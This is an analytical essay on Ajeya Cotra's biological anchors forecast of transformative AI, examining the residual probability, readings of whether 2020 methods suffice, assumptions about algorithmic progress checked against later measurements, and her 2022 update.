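Cotra was not firmly committed to the 10% figure and thought a residual of around 25% could be defensible. She didn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more, though she said she might be missing some arguments. Defending it would mean believing that researchers with evolution's budget, suitable environments and a few years of design work would be as likely as not to fail at something that blind selection achieved. That is a strong claim, but some people lean toward it. Cotra told Filan that some critics thought anything smaller than the evolution hypothesis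 probably wouldn't work. She also described people who said that deep learning "can't take us all the way there" and expected transformative AI in about 70 years.

### How the residual enters the forecast

Cotra drew an arbitrary curve for the residual, which she called a "dummy distribution", because her plotting software scales whatever it draws so that the total probability is one. The curve limits the six hypotheses to 90% of the chart's area, and their share would shrink if the residual grew. Without it, they would have filled the chart as though they were certain to include the answer.

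She called her assumption that the residual means no transformative AI this century "somewhat conservative".

Her own trends show why the assumption is natural. At her optimistic 2020 price, a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP. Hardware improves by at most a factor of a million, to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, and spending on a training run levels off at around a trillion dollars, which together allow about 10^35 FLOP. A requirement of 10^41 is a million times larger, so even the evolution hypothesis contributes to the forecast only through its lower tail and through better algorithms. When Alexander tried slower growth in hardware and spending for Astral Codex Ten, the evolution hypothesis on its own implied that transformative AI probably wouldn't arrive this century, and anything in the residual would take even longer.

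The assumption behind the residual is conservative because it gives other routes no chance of succeeding by 2100. Even if the requirement measured with 2020 methods is far too large to meet, researchers could find a different method in 2045. Developers might also succeed with many specialised systems instead of one large model.

A forecaster can also drop the residual without noticing. In the same exercise, Alexander put 20% on each of five hypotheses and nothing on the genome hypothesis. Those weights add up to 100%, which leaves no probability that all the hypotheses are too low.

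### What a larger residual does to the dates

If the residual contributes nothing this century, its effect on the forecast is easy to calculate:

**P(year) = (1 − r) × Q(year)**

Here r is the residual, and Q is the chance of transformative AI by a given year if one of the six hypotheses is right. With r at 10%, Cotra's forecast reaches 50% in about 2052, so Q for that year is 50% ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. If r were 25%, the chance of transformative AI by 2052 would be 0.75 × 56%, or 42%.

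This calculation shrinks all six weights in the same proportion. A residual of 25% leaves only 75% for the six hypotheses, and Cotra had put 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis and those that need less compute, so that group must lose some weight under any method. Proportional scaling reduces its share to 67% and the evolution weight from 10% to about 8%. This approach suits someone who doubts that the methods of 2020 would work at any scale. Someone who only suspected that Cotra's compute estimates were too low might instead take the extra 15 points from the evolution and long-horizon hypotheses. The chance by 2052 would then fall by less, because each point of weight on those two adds less to it than a point on the hypotheses that need less compute.

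The table applies proportional scaling to the 2052 figure and to the probabilities that Epoch AI lists for 2030 and 2100.

| Residual | Before 2030 | By about 2052 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Cotra's figure) | 8% | 50% | 78% |
| 25% | 7% | 42% | 65% |
| 50% | 4% | 28% | 43% |

If the residual were 25%, the median would move to the year in which Cotra's original curve reaches 60%, some time after 2052. Above about 42%, the forecast has no median date this century, and at 50% it never reaches one half. Removing the residual would move the median only to the year in which the original curve reaches 45%. That curve is already at 47% before 2050, so the 10% residual delays the median by just a few years.

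Raising the residual from 10% to 25% barely changes the near-term figures in absolute terms. It takes about one percentage point off the chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 13 points off the chance before 2100. The effect is still modest over the ten to twenty years that mattered most to Open Philanthropy. Cotra's spreadsheet gave about 20% by 2036 during the interview, and a residual of 25% would lower that to about 17%. Someone focused on that period could therefore have considerable doubt about 2020 methods without much change to the probability they were acting on. This is not true of very large residuals. Cotra told Filan that if someone put only a 10% chance on any amount of computation in the biological range being enough, the model could never give them more than a 10% chance of transformative AI this century.

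The figures in the table treat the residual as fixed, but Cotra let it shrink in her spreadsheet. She told Filan that it falls gradually from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, and that the six hypotheses gain the difference in proportion to their weights. This was her rough allowance for breakthroughs, and it weakens the assumption that the residual means no transformative AI this century. When she held the residual at 10% during the interview, the probability for 2100 fell from about 80% to about 70%, and the curve went "bizarrely flat" after 2080.

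The taper changes the 2052 result only slightly. If the residual falls linearly, it is about 7% by 2052, which makes Q about 54%. With that Q, a fixed residual of 25% would give 40% instead of 42%.

If the residual starts at 50%, whether there is a median can depend on how the residual shrinks. Cotra's residual falls to 3% by 2100, so Q for that year is 78 ÷ 0.97, or about 80%. If the 50% residual lost the same seven percentage points as hers, 43% would remain, and the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would be 46%, too low for a median. If it shrank in the same proportion as hers, 15% would remain, the chance by 2100 would be 68%, and the median would fall in the second half of the century.

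## Which number is the probability that 2020 methods suffice

Cotra's weights give at least four probabilities that 2020 methods would be enough, ranging from 25% to 90%, depending on which training runs count as "scaling up" those methods.

| What counts as scaling up 2020 methods | Hypotheses included | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any run up to the scale of evolution | All six | 90% |
| Any run up to the scale of the long-horizon hypothesis | All except evolution | 80% |
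| Ordinary neural networks of roughly brain scale | Short, medium and long horizon | 65% |
| Only runs too cheap to count as a search for new algorithms | Lifetime and short horizon | 25% |

In Part 3, Cotra attached the same condition, "given 2020 architectures and algorithms", to both the 90% and the 80%. When she looked back at the model in 2022, she used the 80% figure and described it as the chance that 2020 techniques would produce a transformative model with a "large-but-not-astronomically-large" amount of computation and enough data to match.

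On that description, the long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP is merely large, though at the price her report assumed for 2020 it would have cost 10^21 dollars, or roughly ten million years of the world's economic output at the time. The 80% is a judgment about what researchers could do if they were given the computation, which she told Filan to imagine being "just dropped on us".

The chance that 10^38 FLOP would be enough is roughly 75% at most, not 80%, because half of the long-horizon distribution lies above that amount. The four hypotheses that require less compute contribute at most 65 percentage points, the lower half of the long-horizon distribution adds 7.5, and the lower tail of the evolution distribution adds about three.

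### Why the answers diverge

The hypotheses are about amounts of computation. Cotra noted in a footnote to Part 3 that any successful training run of the right size confirms a hypothesis, whatever method it uses. Researchers could confirm the medium-horizon neural-network hypothesis without using gradient descent. For example, they could breed and mutate programs until one was transformative, which would confirm the hypothesis if the total computation came to 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

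This is reasonable for a forecast of dates, since a developer who needs a given amount of computation pays the same for it whatever the method. But it makes the weights hard to read as probabilities about methods, because "neural network" describes how Cotra arrived at a range of computation, while the weight covers any method whose requirement falls in that range.

Another problem with the 65% figure is that each weight is the probability that a hypothesis describes the *least* computation that would work. Suppose researchers in 2020 could have designed a model that learns as efficiently as a baby. The lifetime hypothesis would then be right, and the three neural-network hypotheses would be wrong about the minimum, even though an ordinary network might also have worked with far more computation. So 65% is closer to the chance that ordinary networks are the approach that needs the least computation.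 The chance that they would work at all should be higher, but we can't tell from the weights how much higher.

There is still good reason to leave the lifetime and genome hypotheses out of a total meant to describe existing methods. Cotra told Filan that the lifetime hypothesis would need "a real break from how machine learning works", and that there was little time for one to happen. She said of the genome hypothesis, "we don't make models like that." Her looser reading of the genome hypothesis is an exception, because it assumes an ordinary network. Counting every such case would raise the 65% to as much as 75%.

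### Two readings of "scaling up"

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, ran into this ambiguity in a forum discussion. He had written that he often felt more confident in the biological anchors approach than Open Philanthropy was, because he was more willing to say that developers could literally scale up 2020 algorithms and get transformative AI. When another commenter was surprised, Shah explained that he believed "some obscene amount of compute" would do it, together with 2020 algorithms, the necessary data and some engineering. By engineering he meant something more like tuning the settings of a training run than inventing the Transformer, the network architecture behind GPT-3.

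The other commenter had assumed something that takes much less computation. On this narrower reading, a run at the scale of the genome or medium-horizon hypothesis, or larger, is arguably a search for new algorithms. Such a run also takes so much computation that it seems odd to say anyone "could" do it. Removing those hypotheses leaves the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, whose probabilities add up to 25%.

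The commenter's own figure was about 50%, based on how much of Cotra's combined distribution lay within twelve orders of magnitude of existing training runs. From AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, that range extends to 10^35, which is above the medians of both the genome and medium-horizon distributions. Counting everything up to 10^35 FLOP therefore includes more than half of each distribution, while selecting by hypothesis excludes both.

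Shah answered that the short, medium and long horizons would all count as scaling up 2020 algorithms, and he mostly ignored the genome hypothesis. Adding Cotra's weights for those three horizons gives the 65% total, before any allowance for evolution.

The narrower reading has some support, because a long-horizon run is meant to find something nobody had in 2020, a procedure for learning new skills as efficiently as a person does. But Shah's classification is easier to defend. He classified runs by how developers train the model, which in this case is still gradient descent on a neural network. The short-horizon and medium-horizon hypotheses assume the same kind of network and the same training method, and differ only in whether useful feedback takes less or more than 17 minutes. It's hard to see why a run would become a search for algorithms at 17 minutes. The 25% makes more sense as a view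 about which budgets are realistic.

The two readings differ more clearly on simulated evolution, such as a virtual world full of digital animals, each controlled by a neural network. If developers update those networks with some form of gradient descent, Shah would call it scaling up 2020 algorithms. On the narrower reading, it doesn't count because it is an extremely compute-intensive search for algorithms.

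Now suppose that each animal has a long string of parameters, like DNA, that specifies how to build its brain. The developers change the string at random, see how the animal does, and keep the change if it helped. Shah agreed that this would not be scaling up 2020 algorithms, so it doesn't count as 2020 methods sufficing on either reading. The difference between the two simulations doesn't matter for Cotra's weights, because the evolution hypothesis would be correct if either one produced a transformative model with about 10^41 FLOP.

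Cotra's description of that hypothesis fits both simulations. It relaxes assumptions about model size, data and horizon, all of which are compatible with gradient descent, but she also meant it for people who expect researchers' methods to do worse than gradient descent.

Shah did not think evolution's computation would clearly be enough for such a simulation, with either gradient descent or an evolutionary algorithm. He accepted that simulating the physics of a whole world, starting with perfect copies of bacteria, would eventually produce general intelligence. But that would take far more than 10^41 FLOP, and nobody knows how to set up the starting state. His confidence in scaling therefore didn't come from the comparison with evolution, which is Cotra's main argument for 90%.

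Shah was also stricter than Cotra about invention. She allowed two to five years of design work, which can include a new architecture. The Transformer appeared in 2017, so under her rule it would have counted as a 2014 method. Shah ruled out inventions of that size. Cotra's remarks to Filan fit both positions. She said she was looking for an amount of computation that "doesn't require us to know more things", but then stated the premise that researchers given that computation could work out how to use it within a few years.

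Shah also remembered Cotra putting extra weight on the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses out of a general sense that some problem would come up. He shared the intuition but handled it separately, by moving the model's dates later to allow for making AI systems robust enough to deploy. If he remembered correctly, some of the weight on those two hypotheses reflects general caution about obstacles and has little to do with whether 2020 methods would work. Part 3 sets both weights by subtraction, so there is no way to tell how much of the weight comes from that caution.

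### Whether anyone could carry out the runs

The "could" in the narrower reading raises practical questions that the 80% and 90% figures don't cover, such as how long training would take. Filan asked whether a run might last decades even after somebody could afford it. Cotra replied that researchers can often process most of the data in parallel. In her example, a model that needs 100 million pieces of data handles 100,000 at a time, so training takes only 1,000 sequential steps.

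That works well when each step is short. With a one-year horizon, 1,000 steps in sequence take 1,000 years at human speed. In Part 3, Cotra therefore expected that a long-horizon model would have to run thousands of times per second during training, compared with about once per second at human speed. A thousandfold speedup would cut the 1,000 years to one, but with a 32-year horizon the same number of steps would still take 32 years. She told Filan that she was fairly unsure whether the timing would work out for evolution and for the longer horizons.

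The model's closest figure to the probability that 2020 methods would suffice at a price somebody might pay this century is about 60%. Cotra got it by removing algorithmic progress from her spreadsheet at Filan's request, leaving only cheaper hardware and higher spending. This lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from about 80% to 60%, and by 2036 from about 20% to 12%. If she had left the shrinking residual switched on, it accounts for about four points of the 60%.

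### How far the 80% could move

Cotra allowed for more disagreement about the 80%, the figure she chose in 2022 to describe her confidence in scaling, than about the 90%. She could see someone defending a figure as low as around one third instead of the 80%, while the 25% residual she considered defensible would lower the 90% only to 75%. She also called the split between the hypotheses "more debatable" than the question of whether evolution's computation would be enough.

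A reasonable sceptic who puts one third on the long-horizon hypothesis and those requiring less computation, and accepts a residual of 25%, has 42% left for the evolution hypothesis. This sceptic mostly thinks that training would take far more computation than the default estimate, and gives less weight to the possibility that nothing in the biological range would work. Even with a residual of 50%, the evolution hypothesis would get 17%, more than Cotra gave it.

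If this person cut the weights on the five hypotheses that need less compute in proportion, the other totals would also fall, from 65% to 27% for the three neural-network hypotheses and from 25% to 10% for lifetime plus short horizon. Disagreeing about the default therefore changes the probability about as much as disagreeing about which runs to count.

### What the weights leave open about methods

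Shah claimed that ordinary methods would work at some size, however large. Cotra's weights only place the probability of this between 65% and 100%. It would be 65% if ordinary networks succeeded in the cases covered by the three neural-network hypotheses and in no others. It could be much higher, because ordinary networks might also succeed where a cleverer design would need less compute, and because the evolution weight and the residual both include cases in which the methods work but Cotra's estimates of size or data were too low.

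Part 3 doesn't contain two judgments needed to narrow the range. The first is how much of the evolution weight and the residual to assign to the methods failing, and how much to the estimates being too small. The second is how often an ordinary network would also have worked if the lifetime or genome hypothesis were right. Even the lower end of the range assumes that a successful run in one of the neural-network ranges would use an ordinary neural network, which Cotra's footnote doesn't require.

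## Where algorithmic progress ends and a new paradigm begins

Cotra's weights apply to the methods of 2020, but her forecast runs to 2100, and researchers will keep improving their methods. Part 4 of her report divides these improvements into two kinds. Steady progress comes from refining architectures and learning algorithms, and lowers the compute requirement a little every year. Cotra modelled it by dividing each hypothesis's requirement by a number that grows over time. "Breakthrough" progress makes training a transformative model "broadly feasible" when it had been impossible or astronomically expensive. She modelled this by moving probability out of the residual.

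### Halving times and caps

For each hypothesis, Cotra chose a halving time (how long researchers take to cut the requirement in half) and a cap on the total improvement possible after 2020.

| Hypothesis | Halving time | Room to improve (orders of magnitude) | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 2 | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |
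| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 3 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 4 | 10^38 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 10^41 | 10^36 |

The short-horizon figures don't quite match, since going from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP is an improvement of only one and a half orders of magnitude.

Cotra told Filan that she allowed for less algorithmic progress on the hypotheses that required the least compute, because she assumed they were already closer to optimal. As a result, the hypotheses converge, with the gap between the lifetime and evolution medians shrinking from 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 to 10 by 2100. In Part 3, Cotra noted that the requirement in later years could fall below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which she had cut off the 2020 distributions.

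If the halving times stayed constant, the requirements would reach their caps between 2040 and 2053. Cotra instead used logistic curves, which start out exponential and flatten as they approach a limit, so progress runs out only after 2060. Filan pointed out that such a curve is hard to fit during its exponential phase, because the data then contain little information about where it will flatten. Cotra based her hardware forecast on the past 75 years, in which computing had improved by twelve orders of magnitude, and guessed that it would improve by six more in the next 80. She said she had made up the caps for algorithms with "basically nothing to go on".

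Cotra thought the rate of progress mattered more than the caps, because the caps mostly affect the years after her median. This is true at her halving times, but faster progress would reach the caps much sooner.

Computer scientists know the limits for some problems. Sorting N items by comparing them takes on the order of N log N steps, and existing algorithms already achieve this, so only constant factors can improve. When Cotra spoke to Filan, Open Philanthropy was funding a researcher to collect histories of this kind for many algorithms. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training a neural network to do transformative work.

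### How breakthroughs enter

As the residual in Cotra's spreadsheet shrinks from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, the medium horizon's weight rises from 30% to about 32% and the lifetime hypothesis's from 5% to 5.4%. The forecast accounts for breakthroughs only through these changes in weight.

Part 3 makes the simpler assumption that if the requirement exceeds every hypothesis, transformative AI won't arrive this century. This is compatible with the spreadsheet only if the residual changes its meaning over time. If the residual were always about 2020 methods, it couldn't shrink, because a discovery in 2050 doesn't change how much computation those methods would have needed. It makes more sense as the chance that a given year's methods would still need more computation than any hypothesis predicts. On that reading, seven of the original ten percentage points cover cases in which a breakthrough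 brings the requirement into range by 2100, and Part 3's assumption applies only to the other three.

This allowance barely affects the near-term forecast. If the residual falls in a straight line, it is 8.6% in 2036. The 1.4 points that have moved by then count only to the extent that someone can afford the computation, so all breakthroughs together add about 0.3 percentage points to the 2036 forecast. By 2100 they add about six points by the same arithmetic, or about ten according to the rounded results Cotra read out to Filan. Even these figures are slightly too high, because the model gives a method discovered in 2060 that year's computation requirement, as though researchers had been refining the method since 2020.

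Cotra left out breakthroughs that would move probability from one hypothesis to another. She gave Filan an example in which researchers have a 5% chance in 2020 of knowing how to make the lifetime hypothesis work, and a 50% chance by 2080. To include such shifts, she would have had to invent how the probabilities changed over time, and she didn't think the shifts were an important factor.

If the weight on the lifetime anchor rose in a straight line to 50% by 2080, it would be 17% in 2036. Cotra's trends imply that about 4 × 10^29 FLOP would be affordable by then, well above the lifetime anchor's median requirement. With the other weights scaled down to compensate, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would rise from about 20% to between 24% and 30%.

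Cotra accepted that breakthroughs might bring transformative AI sooner than her model predicted, but she didn't think they were necessary. Karnofsky also writes, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that an algorithmic breakthrough could bring it sooner, and that the model essentially leaves this possibility out.

### The evidence Cotra had in 2020

Of the four components of her model, Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown (2020). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* studied how much computation it takes to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading open-source classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much computation each one used to reach AlexNet's accuracy, stopping it at that point. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0,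 needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. The trend across the models was for the required computation to halve every 16 months.

Some of the saving came from making fewer passes through the training images, and some from using less computation on each image. The result depends a little on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. With 62 passes through the data, the gain would have been 30-fold, but the halving time would have lengthened only to about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown compared the 44-fold gain with the 11-fold improvement that Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have given over the same period.

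In its guide to the report, Epoch AI compared the 44-fold gain from algorithmic progress with a ten-billion-fold increase in training computation since 2010, and gave the difference as one reason for treating computation as the main bottleneck. Even much faster algorithmic progress would have left computation ahead over that decade.

Cotra also looked at commercial software for mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem. Its solving time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Katja Grace's 2013 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, provided further evidence, though it mostly predated deep learning. Cotra relied on Paul Christiano, whose reading of the study put the halving times between 13 and 36 months.

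Cotra's own halving times range from 24 to 42 months. All are slower than the trends for image classifiers and mixed integer programs, though only the one for the lifetime hypothesis falls outside Christiano's range. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints her reasons for assuming slower progress. The studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could reduce the compute needed to train one only indirectly, through improvements on other tasks. A transformative model might also need separate advances in areas like vision, language and motor control before its total compute requirement halved. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the rate in the opposite direction.

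These are reasonable grounds for a slower rate, but they don't explain the low caps. A halving every 13 months for 21 years is an improvement of about 700,000-fold, or nearly six orders of magnitude. Cotra's own evidence therefore included more progress on one problem over two decades than she allowed under any hypothesis over eight decades.

### What later studies measured

Two years later, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated the rate for image classifiers from how accuracy improves with computation and over time, rather than at one fixed level of accuracy. It found that about nine months of new ideas improve accuracy as much as doubling the computation. The paper describes this as consistent with the 16-month figure, but over seven years the nine-month rate gives an improvement of about 670-fold, while the 16-month rate gives about 38-fold.

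The paper attributes part of the difference to the choice of AlexNet as the standard. A low standard tends to hide progress because old methods could already reach it with fairly little compute, so newer ones can save little more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* makes the same point about AI as a whole, and says the apparent rate can vary by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Using a figure from Epoch AI, it puts progress at the frontier at threefold a year, compared with the 30% a year it attributes to Cotra. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

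| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest | Lifetime hypothesis | 1.2-fold | 42 months |
| Cotra, fastest | Medium horizon, long horizon and evolution | 1.4-fold | 24 months |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classifiers at varying accuracy | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
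| Epoch AI's figure in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | Frontier models | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold | 4.6 months |

If progress since 2020 has averaged threefold a year, the six-year total is about 730-fold. That already exceeds the caps for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, and Cotra expected those caps to hold past 2060. At sixfold a year, the total is about 47,000-fold, which exceeds every cap except the one for the evolution hypothesis.

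Cotra's worry about narrow benchmarks is still partly justified. The newer studies also rely on benchmarks that developers can optimize for, and none measures the compute needed to train a transformative model. But her correction, which was to assume slower progress than had been measured on AlexNet's task, went in the wrong direction for frontier models, where measured progress turned out to be faster.

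It is also hard to tell from an average rate where the progress came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested some innovations on small models and took estimates for others from the literature, but together these explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the further gain they could explain came from innovations whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, mainly the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer.

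If a few ideas account for most of the gain, a smooth annual rate averages over long stretches of small improvements and an occasional large jump. The rate also depends on the size of the training run. Most of Cotra's hypotheses concern runs far larger than any in these studies, so extrapolating either the rate or its dependence on size that far is a guess.

### Three ways to classify a new idea

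Cotra allows two to five years for further design work, which makes some later inventions part of the starting point. A forecaster can therefore count a new idea as part of that starting point, as steady progress, or as a breakthrough, and each choice affects the forecast dates differently.

| Classification | Where the idea enters the model | Effect of a tenfold saving in training computation |
|---|---|---|
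| Design within the allowance | The 2020 requirement | None, because the requirement already includes it |
| Steady progress | The falling requirement | None if it is part of the assumed trend; about 2.4 years earlier if it comes on top |
| Paradigm change | The shrinking residual | No change to any hypothesis's requirement; some probability moves out of the residual |

The 2.4 years come from Cotra's trends. Cheaper hardware and higher spending multiply the affordable computation by about 1.9 a year. Algorithmic progress that halves the computation required every two years raises the combined growth to about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 2.4 years.

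#### The Transformer

The Transformer already existed in 2020, so whether it counts as algorithmic progress or a new paradigm matters only if we imagine making the same forecast earlier. A 2014 forecast would have had to include it in the requirement, although nobody had yet thought of it. In 2010 the Transformer was seven years away, too far for the allowance, and the forecaster would have had to choose between steady progress and a paradigm change.

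The Transformer could be classed as ordinary algorithmic progress or as a new paradigm. Hernandez and Brown found that some Transformers had improved on earlier systems even faster than image classifiers had, which suggests ordinary progress at an unusually rapid pace. But if the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, it can look like a useful improvement in a small model and a change of paradigm in a very large one. A forecaster in 2010 who counted it as an addition to the steady trend would have brought the early dates forward, while one who called it a paradigm change would have left them almost unchanged.

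Cotra discussed a related problem with Filan. Her estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't depend on the state of machine learning, so someone in 1960 could have calculated much the same requirement, as though sixty years of better algorithms had made no difference. One of her answers was to compare current technology with nature's, such as cameras with eyes, because technology would have compared less well in 1960. The other was to make the uncertainty about model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction wouldn't change the overall result.

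Her second answer depends on slow progress. At her halving times, ten years of better algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor of 7 to 32. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the reduction is a factor of 59,000, and the year chosen for the comparison with the brain matters a great deal.

#### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of training text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. It used about the same training computation as Gopher but performed better because it trained on more than four times as much text. The researchers concluded that data should grow in proportion to parameters.

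This result came in 2022 and required only careful experiments with an existing architecture, so it fits comfortably within Cotra's allowance. It also lets developers get the same performance with less computation, which is how studies of algorithmic progress define an efficiency gain. Anyone who includes it in the 2020 requirement and then applies a measured rate of progress from 2020 onwards counts the saving twice. It would be hard to call the result a paradigm change, because it changed only the proportions of a training run.

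Chinchilla is also hard to fit into Cotra's training formula, which takes the model's size from the brain and gives about two pieces of feedback per parameter. Chinchilla trained on 20 words or word fragments per parameter, and using that ratio with a brain-sized model raises the short-horizon requirement about ninefold. To count Chinchilla as a reduction in the requirement, a forecaster would also have to shrink the model, and the comparison with the brain doesn't show by how much.

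The double counting would have been minor at the rates Cotra assumed. With a two-year halving time, ending the allowance in 2025 instead of 2022 makes less than a threefold difference. If progress is threefold a year, the difference is 27-fold, and at sixfold a year it is more than 200-fold. A longer allowance would leave more room under the caps, because gains made by 2025 would count as part of the starting point. It would also mean that the 2020 requirement should have been lower.

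#### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Other developers soon trained similar models. These models came four years after 2020, near the end of the allowance, and combined two techniques that researchers already had. Cotra had described a similar training method in Part 3, where she suggested improving code-writing models through reinforcement learning, with rewards based partly on whether the code ran without errors and passed its tests. She expected this to work with techniques very similar to those of 2020.

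Reasoning models count as steady progress if they reach a given result with less training computation. But part of that saving comes from using more computation to answer each question. Cotra's forecast counts only training computation, so it would include the whole saving and none of the extra computation used to answer questions. She imagined a model that works about as cheaply as a person, which limits how much computation developers can shift from training to answering.

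The case for a paradigm change is that these models could do things earlier ones couldn't. Alexander considers this case in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and describes a bend around 2024 in the trend for the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He thinks the bend was probably too small to matter on a scale that spans many orders of magnitude, and concludes that it was not the sort of break that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the report, had expected to make such calculations obsolete.

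That last argument is about the size of the gain, not its kind. A hundredfold saving is only two of the 22 orders of magnitude in Cotra's distribution, but it equals about four years of progress at threefold a year. A better reason not to call reasoning models a new paradigm is that developers still start from a large Transformer trained to predict text, and both of the main techniques were available in 2020. If reasoning models belong within the allowance, they are evidence that 2020 methods could go further than was apparent from the models of 2020, and they give no reason to shrink the residual.

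### What a single multiplier can represent

Applying an annual rate assumes that one number can describe how much better a new method is. For a particular result, that number is a ratio:

**Efficiency multiplier = computation the old method needs ÷ computation the new method needs**

The ratio is the same for every result only if both methods improve at the same rate as they get larger. If the old method instead needs 10^1.1 (about 12.6) times as much computation for each tenfold increase in the new one's, the ratio grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase. A method that saves a factor of ten in runs of 10^23 FLOP would then save a factor of about 63 at 10^31.

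If the old method stops improving before it reaches the result, the multiplier has no finite value. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by using the performance of the oldest model in their study as the standard. Studies that use harder tasks come closer to the limits of older methods, which is one reason to expect those studies to find faster progress.

Cotra divided the requirement when the multiplier was modest, and moved probability out of the residual when a new method made an impossible task feasible. Neither adjustment covers the large but finite multipliers in between. Going from the medium-horizon median to the lifetime median, for instance, takes a three-million-fold saving. The medium-horizon hypothesis caps savings at a thousandfold, and shrinking the residual doesn't help because the probability isn't there. A forecaster would have to shift weight between the hypotheses,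 as in the example Cotra gave Filan.

The spreadsheet also uses a single value for each hypothesis's algorithmic progress in each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised the model as overconfident because it gave quantities such as algorithmic efficiency fixed values instead of probability distributions. A distribution would have left room for rates like those that researchers later measured, but forecasters would still have had to decide which new ideas belonged in the 2020 requirement.

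For transformative AI, the computation the old method needs is the 2020 compute requirement, which Cotra was trying to estimate. Suppose a developer trained a transformative model with 10^28 FLOP. The total multiplier since 2020 would be about one if the requirement had been at the lifetime median, and 10^13 if it had been at the evolution median. To find out which was right, someone would have to train a second transformative model with 2020 methods, using up to ten trillion times as much computation.

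## What the 2022 update changed

In August 2022, two years after finishing most of the work on the report, Cotra posted an update that moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She described it as a list of gradual changes in her thinking rather than a response to any single event. The new dates reflected her personal probabilities, which in 2020 had been close to the model's results.

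| Change | Part of the model it touches | Effect on the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Model size and horizon | Earlier |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Horizon, and so the weights | Earlier |
| A separate "GPT-N" anchor | Horizon, at the bottom of the short band | Earlier |
| Investment and automation speed up research | Rates of algorithmic and hardware progress | Earlier |
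| Computation was cheaper than assumed | Starting price | Earlier |
| Deep learning had kept scaling | Chance that 2020 methods work | Slightly earlier |
| Some benchmarks rose faster than forecasters expected | None | Earlier |
| The Chinchilla result | Data needed per parameter | Later |
| Language models had few commercial uses | None | Later |

### A lower bar

In 2020 Cotra imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model would only need to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because AI would then improve many times faster and the resulting systems could automate science. In her simplified example, a field ten years away from training an AI scientist gets there in one year if AI systems doing the research and engineering speed up progress tenfold.

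One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so the model could be smaller and take less compute to train. Cotra didn't say how much smaller she now expected it to be.

A commenter objected that researchers also need computation for experiments, which would limit how much extra labour could help. Cotra (2026) later used a simple model of this limit in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She assumed that labour and experimental computation are about equally important, so that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour. Ten times the labour would then make algorithmic progress about three times faster, so ten years' work would take about three years, instead of the one year it would take if progress rose in proportion to labour. A tenfold speedup would require a hundred times the labour.

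Because the 2022 update lowered the bar, its dates may not be for the same event as the 2020 dates. The two events are nearly the same if automated AI research quickly leads to automated science and much faster growth. But Cotra suggested in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI soon and a transformed physical world much later. In their view, the 2022 forecast is for an earlier and less dramatic event.

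### Learning new skills

Cotra had expected a long horizon mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person. By 2022 she still hadn't seen much evidence that developers could train this ability with less compute than she had thought, but she had changed her view of whether the first transformative models would need it.

AI research involves a lot of programming, and programming suits short-horizon training. Developers can train on public code, companies' private code and records of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it. Cotra now thought that models working close to their training data could greatly accelerate AI research before any model learned as efficiently as people do. She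 therefore moved weight from the medium and long horizons towards the short one.

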